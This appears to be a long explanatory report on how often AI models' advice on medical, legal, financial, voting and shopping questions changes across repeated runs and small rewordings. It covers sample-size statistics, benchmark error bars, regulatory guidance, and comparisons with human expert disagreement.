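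Even the figure for language is doubtful. It falls to 5.1% without the English answers, and English was the only one of the eight languages in the documented training data for that task's sentiment classifier. Żatuchin has withdrawn an earlier version's advice on how to divide calls between prompts, languages and reruns.

If a study doesn't separate reruns from rewordings, the share of variation it attributes to wording also includes rerun noise. *Brittlebench* therefore treats its figure for wording as an upper limit.

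### How many runs are enough

Suppose the model gives its most common recommendation with probability p. The chance that n runs all give it is pⁿ. Any p for which this chance is below 5% is hard to reconcile with n matching runs, so the lower limit at 95% confidence is

lower limit = 0.05^(1/n)

For mixed results, the same reasoning uses the binomial distribution.

| Result | What it establishes at 95% confidence |
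|---|---|
| 4 of 5 runs agree | the recommendation's share is above 34% |
| 5 of 5 | above 55% |
| 8 of 10 | above 49% |
| 10 of 10 | above 74% |
| 29 of 29 | above 90% |
| 59 of 59 | above 95% |
| 0 of 100 runs give a certain answer | that answer's share is below 3% |

Five matching answers out of five are barely enough to establish that the model gives this recommendation more often than not. Four out of five are not enough, and neither are eight out of ten. These conclusions use one-sided confidence limits. For five out of five, the more common two-sided 95% interval starts at 48%, which is just below half.

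The last row matters most for safety. A hospital that sees no dangerous dose in 100 runs can't rule out that one run in 34 contains one. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the rate after n clean runs is 3/n, so ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean runs.

The number of runs needed depends on the purpose. Estimating an 80% share to within 10 percentage points either way takes about 62 runs, and to within 5 points about 246. If one prompt yields "restart" 80% of the time and another 50%, a tester needs about 40 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. These figures assume that the runs are independent and that the model stays the same, and the results apply only to the wording tested.

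In another paper, Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, proposes a protocol for repeated questions about which brands a model recommends. It starts with a small pilot that estimates two variances: the variance between the things the tester wants to tell apart (such as different questions) and the residual variance within each. A reliability coefficient G then gives the share of the variance in the averages that reflects real differences:

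G = variance between / (variance between + residual variance / n)

For G to reach 0.8, a common target, the number of runs must be n = 4 × residual variance / variance between questions. For 250 different questions about brands, one run was enough because the answers differed so much from question to question. For five versions of one question about gifts, G was only 0.27 after five runs, with an interval from 0 to 0.52. By the formula, reaching 0.8 would take 56 runs, but the pilot was too small to set any upper limit. G measures how well the averages distinguish one question from another, so it can be high even when the answer to a particular question flips often.

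An earlier version of the protocol recommended fixed numbers of runs, but Żatuchin withdrew those recommendations after finding that the reliability figures behind them matched the output of a synthetic data generator. In new simulations with five runs per condition, the standard rank test detected even a large difference in brand counts between two conditions only 15 to 19% of the time. Reaching 80% took 15 to 25 runs. All the datasets come from Żatuchin's research group, and a company he is affiliated with sells a product that uses the protocol. The pilot rule doesn't depend on those data because it follows from the formula for G.

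### Error bars on test scores

Organizations that choose a model usually look at its average score on a set of test questions. Much current practice in putting error bars on such scores goes back to Evan Miller of Anthropic, who in 2024 proposed treating the questions as a sample from a larger population of possible questions. With n questions and K runs of each, the standard error of the average is

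√((question variance + rerun variance / K) / n)

If 100 questions have a question variance of 0.15 and a rerun variance of 0.05, running each question once gives a standard error of 4.5 percentage points. Running each ten times takes 900 more calls and reduces the standard error only to 3.9 points, while adding 100 questions and running each once reduces it to 3.2. Messing found the same pattern on a large multiple-choice test. Running every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same number of calls first for more questions and then for more wordings.

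Some published error bars reflect only the variation between reruns. On the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of computer tasks, these error bars do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. When Messing recalculated them to include the variation between tasks and between the software frameworks that run the models, they overlapped for all 16 pairs. He recommends treating error bars based only on reruns as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

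Whether error bars based on rerun noise are too narrow depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, released in February 2026, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on one fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on the wider set of similar questions. Rerun noise is the right basis for an error bar on benchmark accuracy, but a hospital needs generalized accuracy because it wants to know about patients who aren't in the test.

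An average score also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. A model that scores 83% might be right every time on 83% of the questions, or right 83% of the time on every question. Two runs would never differ in correctness in the first case, but would differ 28% of the time in the second. NIST reports a less extreme difference between two sets of reasoning puzzles on which models averaged roughly 83%. Results for individual questions were more consistent on the puzzles about data tables than on those about logical fallacies.

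Faghih and colleagues propose reporting, alongside the average, the chance that a model answers correctly on at least one of five wordings of a question and the chance that it does so on all five. Two versions of Llama had nearly the same average on a general-knowledge test, but one scored about 10 points higher on the first figure and about 10 points lower on the second. The first figure suits a programmer who can test each answer and try again. For someone who asks once and acts on the reply, the average is still the right figure, and the second shows how far the model can be trusted however people phrase the question.

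### What official and scholarly rules require

In the United States, the most directly relevant text is the draft guidance that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published in January 2025, from which Shyr and colleagues took the terms repeatability and reproducibility. It recommends that manufacturers of medical devices that contain AI measure both, but it isn't binding. MedTech Dive reports that the director of the FDA's device center has said the agency plans to issue a final version. An FDA agenda places that version on its B-list, the lower of two priority levels. In August, the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before they reach the market.

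Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle, but it sets no limit on how often answers may differ between runs. A system that is right in 80% of runs, month after month, arguably performs consistently even though users get conflicting answers. The requirement was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it. Many everyday uses of a general chatbot, such as asking which laptop to buy, fall outside the high-risk category.

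Guidance for people who test models is more specific, but voluntary. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, advises evaluators in *Best Practice* (2026) to run each test item several times, document the number of runs, and report standard errors or intervals. It also advises them to record the model version, provider, prompt templates and settings. The document sets no minimum number of runs and lets evaluators balance the number against their budget. It builds on a US draft, on which NIST invited comments until March 31, 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

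Medical researchers have two reporting guidelines, both published in 2025. TRIPOD-LLM covers biomedical studies of language models in general, and researchers who follow it report the model version, the prompts and settings such as temperature and seed. CHART covers studies of chatbots that give health advice. Researchers who follow it also describe how they queried the chatbot, including the date and whether they ran each prompt in a separate session. These details let other researchers repeat a study, but a paper can include all of them and still use only one run per question.

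### A disclosure line for one piece of advice

These rules address manufacturers, evaluators and researchers, so they don't tell a doctor or a bank customer how stable the answer on the screen is. A service that gives advice could add a line like this one, with invented figures:

> The model recommended **restarting the blood thinner before discharge** in 9 of 10 fresh runs of your question (95% interval: 55% to nearly 100%) and in 16 of 20 runs that each used a different wording (56% to 94%). All other runs recommended waiting. The runs used the October 1, 2026 version of ExampleModel on December 3, 2026, with default settings and web search off. These figures measure consistency, not accuracy.

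The line has to give counts, because "90% agreement" could mean 9 of 10 runs or 900 of 1,000. It needs separate figures for reruns and rewordings, since agreement can be high across reruns but low across rewordings. Using a new wording for each of the 20 runs keeps them independent, which the interval requires. The rewordings must preserve every medical fact, or the model may be answering a different question.

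The line should also include the minority recommendation, because a doctor will react differently to "wait" than to "restart at double the dose". The version, date and settings matter because the figures stop applying when any of these change. The final sentence is needed because a reader could easily take 16 out of 20 to mean an 80% chance that restarting is right.

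## How often advice changes when the same question is repeated

Researchers have repeated identical questions to models in medicine, law, finance, voting and shopping. When a model had to choose among a few options, two runs typically disagreed about 5% to 30% of the time. The rate depends on the model and how hard the questions are. Published figures also differ because researchers count changes in different ways.

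### Hospital decisions and patients' questions

The ulcer patient is one of four cases that Landon and colleagues gave to six models. In the other three, the doctor must decide whether to transfuse a man with heart failure whose hemoglobin has fallen just below the usual threshold, whether to discharge a man with pneumonia despite a slightly worse kidney test result, and whether to give a woman a substitute blood thinner while she is off apixaban for a procedure. Each model answered each case five times, giving 24 sets of five answers.

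All five answers agreed in 12 of the 24 sets. Six sets split 4 to 1 and six split 3 to 2, so on average two runs of the same model on the same case disagreed 25% of the time. On the ulcer case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet always recommended waiting to restart the blood thinner. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash recommended restarting it in four runs out of five, while o1 and Grok 3 recommended waiting in three out of five. Newer models have since replaced all five of these models.

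The sixth model, OpenEvidence, is built for medicine and never changed its recommendation on any case. But on the ulcer case, it was the only model that didn't suggest any further care, such as a drug to reduce stomach acid. On the pneumonia case, Gemini recommended keeping the patient in the hospital in all five runs, but it consistently misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury.

In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 107 real cases of bile duct and pancreatic cancer from a South Korean hospital, where a board of specialists had already decided on treatment. Between November 2025 and May 2026, they gave each case to each model four times through its ordinary web app. The models had to choose between surgery, chemotherapy, radiation, surveillance and further tests.

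The later answers differed from the first in 12.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Pro, 22.7% for GPT-5.2, 28.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 30.2% for GPT-4o, the oldest of the four. Comparing every pair of runs gives similar rates, from 12.9% to 32.2%. In 10 of the 107 cases, GPT-5.2's four answers had no single most common recommendation.

This variation affected which model looked best. In the first run, GPT-4o matched the board most often, in 78 of 107 cases, and Claude least often, in 52. When the researchers used each model's most common answer and left out ties, Gemini came first, and the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 24 percentage points to 8. A hospital that tested each model only once could easily have picked a different model than it would have after repeated tests.

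Sampling alone probably doesn't explain these swings. Two runs of Claude disagreed on 26% of cases, so the rerun variance per case is at most half that, or 0.13. Over 107 cases, rerun noise should therefore give Claude's match with the board a standard deviation of at most about √(0.13 / 107), or 3.5 percentage points. The actual standard deviation across the four rounds was 7.8 points. For GPT-5.2, it was 6.7 points, and the limit was similar.

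The software behind the web apps, or something else, may have changed between rounds. The researchers couldn't see the apps' settings, and a hidden router sent each question to one of two versions of GPT-5.2. The figures may therefore overstate how much a fixed model varies, but they are still a fair guide to what a doctor using these apps would experience, because she would run into the same changes.

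Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, tested questions that patients might ask at home. In July 2026 they put 150 questions about breathing problems to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1, then repeated them all about ten days later. Respiratory physicians compared each pair of answers and decided whether the patient would act differently. (Using a model judge for this would have added a second source of variation, since its verdicts can also change between runs.)

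The two answers would have led to the same action for 94.0% of questions with ChatGPT, 89.3% with Gemini and 84.7% with Grok. Outright contradictions were rare, occurring in one of 150 pairs for ChatGPT, three for Gemini and five for Grok. Large differences in urgency, such as emergency care in one answer and home care in the other, occurred in two, five and eight pairs, respectively. The physicians counted a pair as consistent even if both answers were unsafe, so these rates don't measure safety.

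Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, reviewed 31 studies of models as cancer advisers and found that only nine had repeated their queries. In one of the nine, only 32% of ChatGPT's answers about breast cancer patients were fully consistent. In another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 100% consistent on head and neck cancer. The reviewers take this as a sign that stability varies between models, but the two studies covered different cancers and may have defined consistency differently, so the gap may not be due to the models.

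### Legal disputes

Because a lawsuit usually has two sides, changes in a model's answer are easy to count. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, built 500 questions from US federal appeals cases in which one of the three judges had dissented. They had o1 condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side, with the names changed so that models would be less likely to recognize the case. They asked three models which side should win, 20 times per question at temperature 0.

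Blair-Stanek and Van Durme call a model unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers differs from the others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. Newer models have replaced all three.

Two runs can agree even on an unstable question, so a model that is unstable on half of the questions contradicts itself less than half of the time. If 19 of 20 answers favor one side, two runs disagree 10% of the time. If the answers split 10 to 10, they disagree 53% of the time. Across all 500 questions, the chance that two runs disagreed was therefore between 5% and 27% for Gemini, between 4% and 23% for GPT-4o, and between 1% and 6% for Claude. The true rates for Gemini and GPT-4o are probably well below the upper limits, because both models gave almost unanimous answers to a disproportionate number of questions.

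The researchers also tried o1, which only runs at temperature 1, on 50 of the questions. It was unstable on 14 of them, or 28%, with a margin of error of 12 percentage points. So it was probably more stable at temperature 1 than GPT-4o was at temperature 0. The researchers suggest that o1's longer reasoning may lead to more consistent conclusions, but they could not test this because the model is closed.

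### Savings, votes and purchases

Financial advice often comes as an amount, so repeated answers can be compared by how much that amount changes. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) had about 1,000 Americans write their own prompts about spending and investing. GPT-5.2 wrote the advice in 200 words or fewer, and a smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, converted it into numbers, including how much to spend over the year and what share of savings to hold in stocks.

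Either step could introduce variation. To separate them, the researchers first repeated the whole process five times for each person, then kept one piece of written advice fixed and repeated only the conversion. With the whole process, the median standard deviation was $3,220 for annual spending and 6.5 percentage points for the share in stocks. With the conversion alone, it was $335 and 1.6 points. Squaring these figures gives variances, which can be added across the two steps. The conversion accounts for only about 1% of the variance in spending and 6% of the variance in the stock share, so almost all of the variation comes from the written advice.

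For the median person, $3,220 a year is about $270 a month. If the recommended stock shares follow a bell curve, two answers to the same prompt will differ by about 7 points on average, which is $3,500 for someone with $50,000 in savings. That may not matter much to a young saver with decades to adjust, but half of the respondents got advice that varied more than this. (People's own answers about risk can also vary, and *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) uses repeated answers of that kind to audit models' financial advice.)

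Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, used a survey of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election. They gave Gemini 3 Flash each person's views on taxes, immigration and climate policy, along with how important each issue was to that person, and asked it to name the best party. When they repeated the exercise, Gemini named a different party for 15% of the voters, about 900 people. Each party's share of the recommendations was still practically identical, because the switches canceled out.

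The repetition helped with the researchers' main question, which was about bias. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the voters, compared with about 19% for a standard formula that matches voters to parties using experts' ratings of the parties' positions. Because the totals barely moved between runs, chance can't explain that gap. Atkinson and Saproza conclude that the reliability of their findings is no cause for concern, which is reasonable for findings about totals but would not reassure a voter who wants to know which party suits her.

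Their setup also differs from an ordinary chat. They submitted the voters in files of 20, so each recommendation shared a prompt with 19 others, and told the model to write only a party name. A voter who described her views in a conversation might get answers that vary either more or less between runs.

Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* covers a test of shopping recommendations by Rand Fishkin of the research company SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai, a startup that tracks AI answers. In November and December 2025, hundreds of volunteers collected 2,961 answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search. The chance that ChatGPT or Google would give the same list of brands twice was below 1 in 100.

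According to Search Engine Journal, the figure is for repeated runs of the same prompt, but the marketing magazine Communicate reports that the 600 volunteers could phrase their prompts in their own words. If Communicate is right, some of the variation comes from differences in wording.

Requiring identical lists is also a very strict test. Suppose a model chooses from 12 brands and includes each one in 80% of its lists, independently of the others. Two lists will both include or both omit a given brand 68% of the time, so they name exactly the same brands with probability 0.68¹², or just under 1%. A shopper could therefore see a different list every time even though each brand appears quite reliably. Search Engine Land similarly concludes that, for companies tracking their brands in AI answers, a brand's position in a list is too unstable to mean anything, but how often it appears over many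 runs may be informative. Fishkin considers it an open question how many runs this would take.

### Comparing the results

The last column of this table converts each result, where possible, into the chance that two runs disagree.

| Study | Models | Questions and runs | Published result | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landon and colleagues, hospital decisions | Six models, spring 2025 | 4 cases, 5 runs | Most common answer in 60% to 100% of runs | 25% on average |
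| Jo and colleagues, cancer treatment | GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025–26 | 107 cases, 4 runs | 12.8% to 30.2% differ from first answer | 13% to 32% |
| Xiao and colleagues, breathing problems | ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.1, July 2026 | 150 questions, 2 runs | 84.7% to 94.0% clinically consistent | 6% to 15% |
| Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, lawsuits | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 500 questions, 20 runs | Unstable on 10.6%, 43.0% and 50.4% | 1–6%, 4–23% and 5–27% |
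| Choukhmane and colleagues, personal finance | GPT-5.2 | About 950 people, 5 runs | Standard deviation of $3,220 in spending and 6.5 points in stock share | Not a choice between options |
| Atkinson and Saproza, voting | Gemini 3 Flash | 6,022 voters, 2 runs | Same party for 85% | 15% |
| SparkToro, shopping, from Search Engine Journal | ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI search, late 2025 | 12 prompts, 2,961 answers in total | Same list less than 1% of the time | Over 99% of lists |

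The published results can't be used to rank the fields, even with the figures in the last column, partly because some results depend on the number of runs. If a model gives a minority answer in 5% of runs, the chance of at least one disagreement is 23% in five runs and 64% in twenty. The same model would therefore look far less stable in the legal study than in one that asked each question only twice.

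Converting to pairs of runs removes that problem, but the studies still differ in what they count as a change. Jo and colleagues sorted plans by the treatment that comes first, so a switch from immediate surgery to chemotherapy followed by surgery counts as a change, but a switch from one chemotherapy drug to another doesn't. Xiao and colleagues ignored any difference that wouldn't affect what the patient does. The number of options also matters, since a model that picks among seven parties can change its answer in more ways than one that picks between two litigants.

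The questions also differ in difficulty. Landon and colleagues wrote cases on which they knew doctors disagree, and every legal question had divided a panel of judges. Jo and colleagues took nearly all the cases that came before one hospital's board in a year. Xiao and colleagues excluded some hard questions, discarding ten for which they could not establish a stable reference answer. The lower rates Xiao and colleagues found therefore don't show that models are more reliable on questions about lungs than on legal questions.

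Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons across studies. On the same cancer cases, two runs disagreed 32.2% of the time for GPT-4o and 25.5% for GPT-5.2. That is some evidence that newer models are more stable, but the confidence intervals for the chance-corrected agreement overlap. The rate for Gemini 3 Pro was 12.9%, and the gap between it and GPT-5.2 was larger than the gap between the two GPT models. Newer versions have since replaced nearly all the models in the table, so the exact rates are mainly useful as a guide to how much answers can vary.

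### Do answers change only on close calls?

Advice may flip between runs because the options are almost equally good. Landon and colleagues were not surprised by the variation they found, because their cases had several justifiable answers. Users could safely ignore the problem on straightforward questions only if near-ties explained all flips.

Repeated runs disagree often only if the model gives the options fairly similar probabilities. But experts may not find those questions close, and the model may answer consistently on questions that divide experts. Each of the 500 legal questions split a panel of judges 2 to 1, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same answer all 20 times on 447 of them.

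If the balance of the arguments caused the flips, different models should also flip on the same questions. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found 24 questions on which all three models were unstable, about twice the 11.5 expected if the models' instability were unrelated. But the correlations in stability between pairs of models were only 0.12 to 0.18, so one model's stability explains at most about 3% of the variance in another's. Most of the instability was particular to each model. All the questions were hard, though, and a mix of easy and hard ones would probably have produced stronger correlations.

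The hospital cases also fit the explanation poorly. Three models usually recommended discharging the pneumonia patient and three usually recommended another day in the hospital, so the question seems evenly balanced. But this case had the fewest flips of the four, with two runs of the same model disagreeing only 13% of the time on average. Five of the six models usually recommended against giving a substitute blood thinner, and all six cited or alluded to guidelines that generally advise against it. Yet Grok and Gemini each split 3 to 2 across their own runs. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a model's answers can vary between runs even on a question where the other models mostly agree.

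Xiao and colleagues provide the best evidence on clear-cut questions, because a panel of clinicians had agreed on a reference answer to each one. Even so, a model's two answers to the same question would have led the patient to act differently for 9 of the 150 questions with ChatGPT, 16 with Gemini and 23 with Grok. A model's answers can also vary on a question with one right answer if the model can't work it out, as GPT-4o's did on college mathematics questions.

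Two further findings concern agreement with experts rather than changes between runs, so they don't directly test the close-call explanation. Jo and colleagues found that all four models' first answers differed from the board's decision for none of the 31 patients whose tumors surgeons could not remove, and for 17 of the other 76. Among those 76, the rate was about the same for clearly removable tumors (8 of 35) as for borderline ones (9 of 41). Konzmann and colleagues report that models match specialists better on routine cancers with firm guidelines than on rare or complex ones, but they compared studies that used different models and prompts. A model could match experts more often on easy cases because it changes its answer less, because its usual answer is right more often, or both.

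Advice probably changes more often on hard questions, but it can also change on questions that look easy to the user. The doctor knows that the ulcer case is a judgment call and may think to ask twice, but a patient who asks whether his breathlessness can wait until Monday has no warning that the answer could change.

### Human experts disagree too

Human experts are inconsistent too, so it may seem unfair to criticize models for inconsistency. In the 500 appeals cases, three judges heard the same arguments and one reached the opposite conclusion. In *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024) asked professional and lay advisers how much of their savings various fictional investors should put into risky assets. The recommendations depended on the investor's circumstances, as they should, but also on the adviser's own characteristics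 and portfolio.

Opposite answers to the same question can both be soundly reasoned, which is a good reason not to expect one correct answer to every question. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of opposite answers for Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in the weight given to each argument. In a case about limits on commercial speech, for example, the outcome depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the models answered yes in some runs and no in others. Judges often disagree about such standards, so this kind of flip is not evidence of incompetence.

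But these examples show different experts disagreeing, which is comparable to different models disagreeing. In the hospital study, the six models' usual recommendations split 3 to 3 on two cases, 4 to 2 on one and 5 to 1 on the other. Each model also varies from run to run, as one expert might when judging the same case twice. None of the studies in the table measured how often experts do that, so we can't tell from them whether a model contradicts itself more often than a doctor or a lawyer does.

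The respiratory study provides the closest measured comparison. Two physicians independently read all 900 answers and rated how urgently each one told the patient to seek care, on a five-level scale. They agreed with a weighted kappa of 0.89 (a version of kappa that counts larger gaps as worse disagreements). The agreement in urgency between a model's first and second answers was 0.86 for ChatGPT, 0.77 for Gemini and 0.69 for Grok. On this measure, ChatGPT's repeated answers agreed almost as closely as the two physicians' ratings.

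However, the physicians had an easier task. They only had to identify the urgency that a text recommended, and they had a scoring manual and practice on 70 other answers. Two physicians advising the patients directly would probably have agreed less often. The comparison suggests that the best of the three models is not wildly inconsistent by human standards, but it can't show that the model is as consistent as a physician who gives advice.

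Inconsistency in models could still do harm even if experts were equally inconsistent. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare the models to James Shull, a Virginia judge who tossed a coin to resolve a hard child custody case. The state's supreme court permanently removed him from the bench. The comparison is too harsh for a model that favors the same side in 19 runs out of 20, and a model, unlike a coin, takes the arguments into account. The comparison fits better when the runs split evenly, because the side favored in any one run then depends on chance, even though the model gives reasons for its opinion.

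Human institutions also make some of their disagreement visible. Dissenting judges publish opinions, and the South Korean cancer board recorded its confidence as high in 88 of the 107 cases, moderate in 12 and low in 7. In the hospital study, none of the six models' answers mentioned that the cases were inherently uncertain, although some used hedged wording. A doctor would have learned less about the state of medical opinion from one answer about the ulcer patient than from asking two colleagues.

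It is also much easier to repeat a question to a model than to a person. A patient who wants a second opinion needs another appointment, but a chatbot user only needs to open a new chat. With the 80/20 model from the simplified ulcer case, someone who hopes to hear "wait" has a 67% chance of getting that answer at least once in five tries. If he shows his doctor only that answer, she will have no way of knowing about the others.

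## How much advice changes with small changes in the question

Small changes to a question don't all matter in the same way. Some only reword it. One doctor may ask whether the ulcer patient should "restart her blood thinner" and another whether she should "resume anticoagulation", perhaps with a typing error, but the decision is the same. Other changes are incidental and should not affect the answer. For example, the patient's daughter may send the same facts in a frightened tone, or mention that she drove her mother to the hospital. Others add a relevant fact, such as that the patient had a stroke last year, which makes a delay more dangerous.

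Changes in advice count against a model when they come from rewordings or incidental details, but not when they come from relevant facts. A model that ignored an important fact, such as a stroke, would give very stable but bad advice, so a test of stability should also check that the advice changes when something important does.

Testers can't always tell whether rewording a question has also changed its meaning, because wording carries information. A patient who writes "I think it was maybe chest pain" gives a doctor some reason to doubt the account. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) accept that no rewording of a medical case is certain to preserve its meaning, since small changes can affect the emphasis or how reliable the patient seems.

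It is also hard to judge whether a question's purpose should change the answer. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), researchers gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the same statistics either as an academic question or as a request for practical advice. The models were careful about inferring causes in 92% to 100% of answers to the academic version, but in only 7% to 18% of answers to the practical one. This change looks like a fault because the statistics are no better evidence of a cause in the practical version, though a manager who needs a decision may not want a discussion of method.

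### Rewordings and the order of options

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* by Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) reports the best medical test of rewording on recent models. They wrote 50 clinical dilemmas with two defensible options each, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against his will. On 24 of them, no more than 70% of a panel of 25 physicians chose the same option. They then reworded the ethically important phrases, changing from 20% to all of the words, and ran each version ten times on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

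When the prompt stayed the same, about 3% of runs departed from the model's usual choice. When the researchers reworded it, the average stayed below 9% however many words changed. The difference from 3% was not statistically significant, but there could still be a real increase. When they reversed a relevant fact, so that a patient who had wanted one treatment now wanted the other, the rate rose sharply. The models' choices therefore depended on the content of these cases and were not just habitual.

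Many other tests report only averages, which can hide changes in individual answers. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on 262 reworded questions about which of two problems to deal with first. The rewording produced no reliable shift in how often the models put a living being first, but switches in opposite directions may have canceled out, as they did in the German voting study. *SecJev* (2026) reports both accuracy and the share of answers that changed for small models that answer security questions. Rewording lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point but changed between 2% and 5% of the answers. On one task, 23% of a model's answers changed while its accuracy moved by one percentage point.

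Rewording the instructions can have a larger effect than rewording the question. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to label 1,000 work tasks by whether AI could automate them. Each of three rewordings of the instructions produced the same yes-or-no label as the original for 84% to 89% of tasks. The mismatches include some variation that would occur even if the model were rerun with the same instructions.

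Changing the order of the options is a purer test, because it adds no information. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example in which Phi-3-mini, a small older model, was asked what type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. The researchers put the correct answer, "heat", in each of the four positions. The model chose option A every time, so it was right once and wrong three times.

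Early studies reported very large effects from small changes in the question. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, who found accuracy gaps of roughly 13% to 75% when they reordered the answer options. They suspected that order matters when a model is uncertain between its top two or three choices. A 2026 test by Tamba, cited in the same paper, partly fits this idea because it detected a preference for certain positions only where a model's accuracy was between about 60% and 95%.

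The best models are now much less sensitive to small changes in the question. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the answer options on law school admission questions changed 0.5% to 6.2% of answers from leading models and 25% to 30% from small ones. Shuffling made wrong answers right about as often as right answers wrong, which suggests that much of the change was ordinary variation between runs.

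Long lists are harder, at least for small models. In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), shuffling 20 options changed 17.8% of answers from Qwen3-8B and 11.0% from Gemma 4 12B. The researchers also kept the serious candidates in place and shuffled only the options that the model had given almost no chance when it judged them one at a time. This changed 15.3% and 6.0% of answers, respectively. Someone who pastes a list of 20 laptops into such a model could get a different recommendation because the unlikely choices were listed in a different order.

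### Tone, typing errors and gender in patients' messages

Real patients also differ in how they write. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested nine changes to the text that should not affect medical advice. They used 61 summaries of cancer patients with questions and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving out conditions for which gender matters. Four models, including GPT-4, answered each version three times at temperature 0.7. A small Llama model then recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral.

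The researchers counted how often these recommendations changed after each edit and subtracted how often they changed when the original message was rerun. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, for six of the nine edits.

| Change to the message | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| More dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| More hesitant language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
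| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

On average, the edits made the models about 4 percentage points more likely to tell patients to manage at home when clinicians had judged that they needed more care. Some edits, such as extra spaces, gave no information a doctor could use, though dramatic or hesitant language arguably might.

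This design shows that the edits add variation beyond reruns, but not that the models respond to gender or tone in particular, because a model may react to any change in the text. Yang and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-R1 on 919 exam cases. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers and paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, a difference well within what chance could produce.

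Yang and colleagues reanalyzed *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), in which Gourabathina and colleagues had found that changes to gender and style affected models more than clinicians. Yang's team compared each edit with a paraphrase that changed a similar share of the text, because heavier paraphrasing changed more answers. For example, when a small Llama model was asked whether patients could manage at home, paraphrasing 5% of the text changed 6% of its answers, and paraphrasing 60% changed 14%.

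Only 5 of 120 comparisons remained significant, all for dramatic language on the smaller of two Llama models. Comparing the edits with reruns alone would have been misleading. That comparison showed an effect in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but 12 of those effects disappeared when the researchers compared the edits with paraphrases.

The reanalysis used only 100 cases, so it could have missed modest effects. It tested whether gender caused the changes in advice, which matters more to an auditor who suspects bias than to a patient. A patient whose advice changes because of an irrelevant edit is no better off if a paraphrase would have changed it too.

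Asking doctors is one way to settle which edits should matter. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had physicians and five models judge original and edited cases. Among cases where most physicians gave the same recommendation for both versions, the edits lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 3.6 points and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2, while the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8.

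The physicians were stable partly because the researchers selected cases for that stability, but this selection doesn't explain the models' losses. The study had no paraphrase comparison, so those losses may again be a response to rewriting of any kind. All five models are also now old, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to current ones.

### Does rigid scoring exaggerate the problem?

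Some reported sensitivity to wording comes from the way researchers score answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 templates with different instructions and answer formats. One common automatic scoring method compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options and ignores its written answer. With this method, the accuracy of the small model Gemma-2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

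The objection is convincing for average scores, but the same paper's evidence of stability is weaker for single questions. Human annotators checked 50 questions from each set under all 12 templates. The answer was right every time or wrong every time for 73% of the questions, and for only 52% of a set of graduate-level science questions. The models always took the most likely token, so deliberate randomness can't explain why the other questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others.

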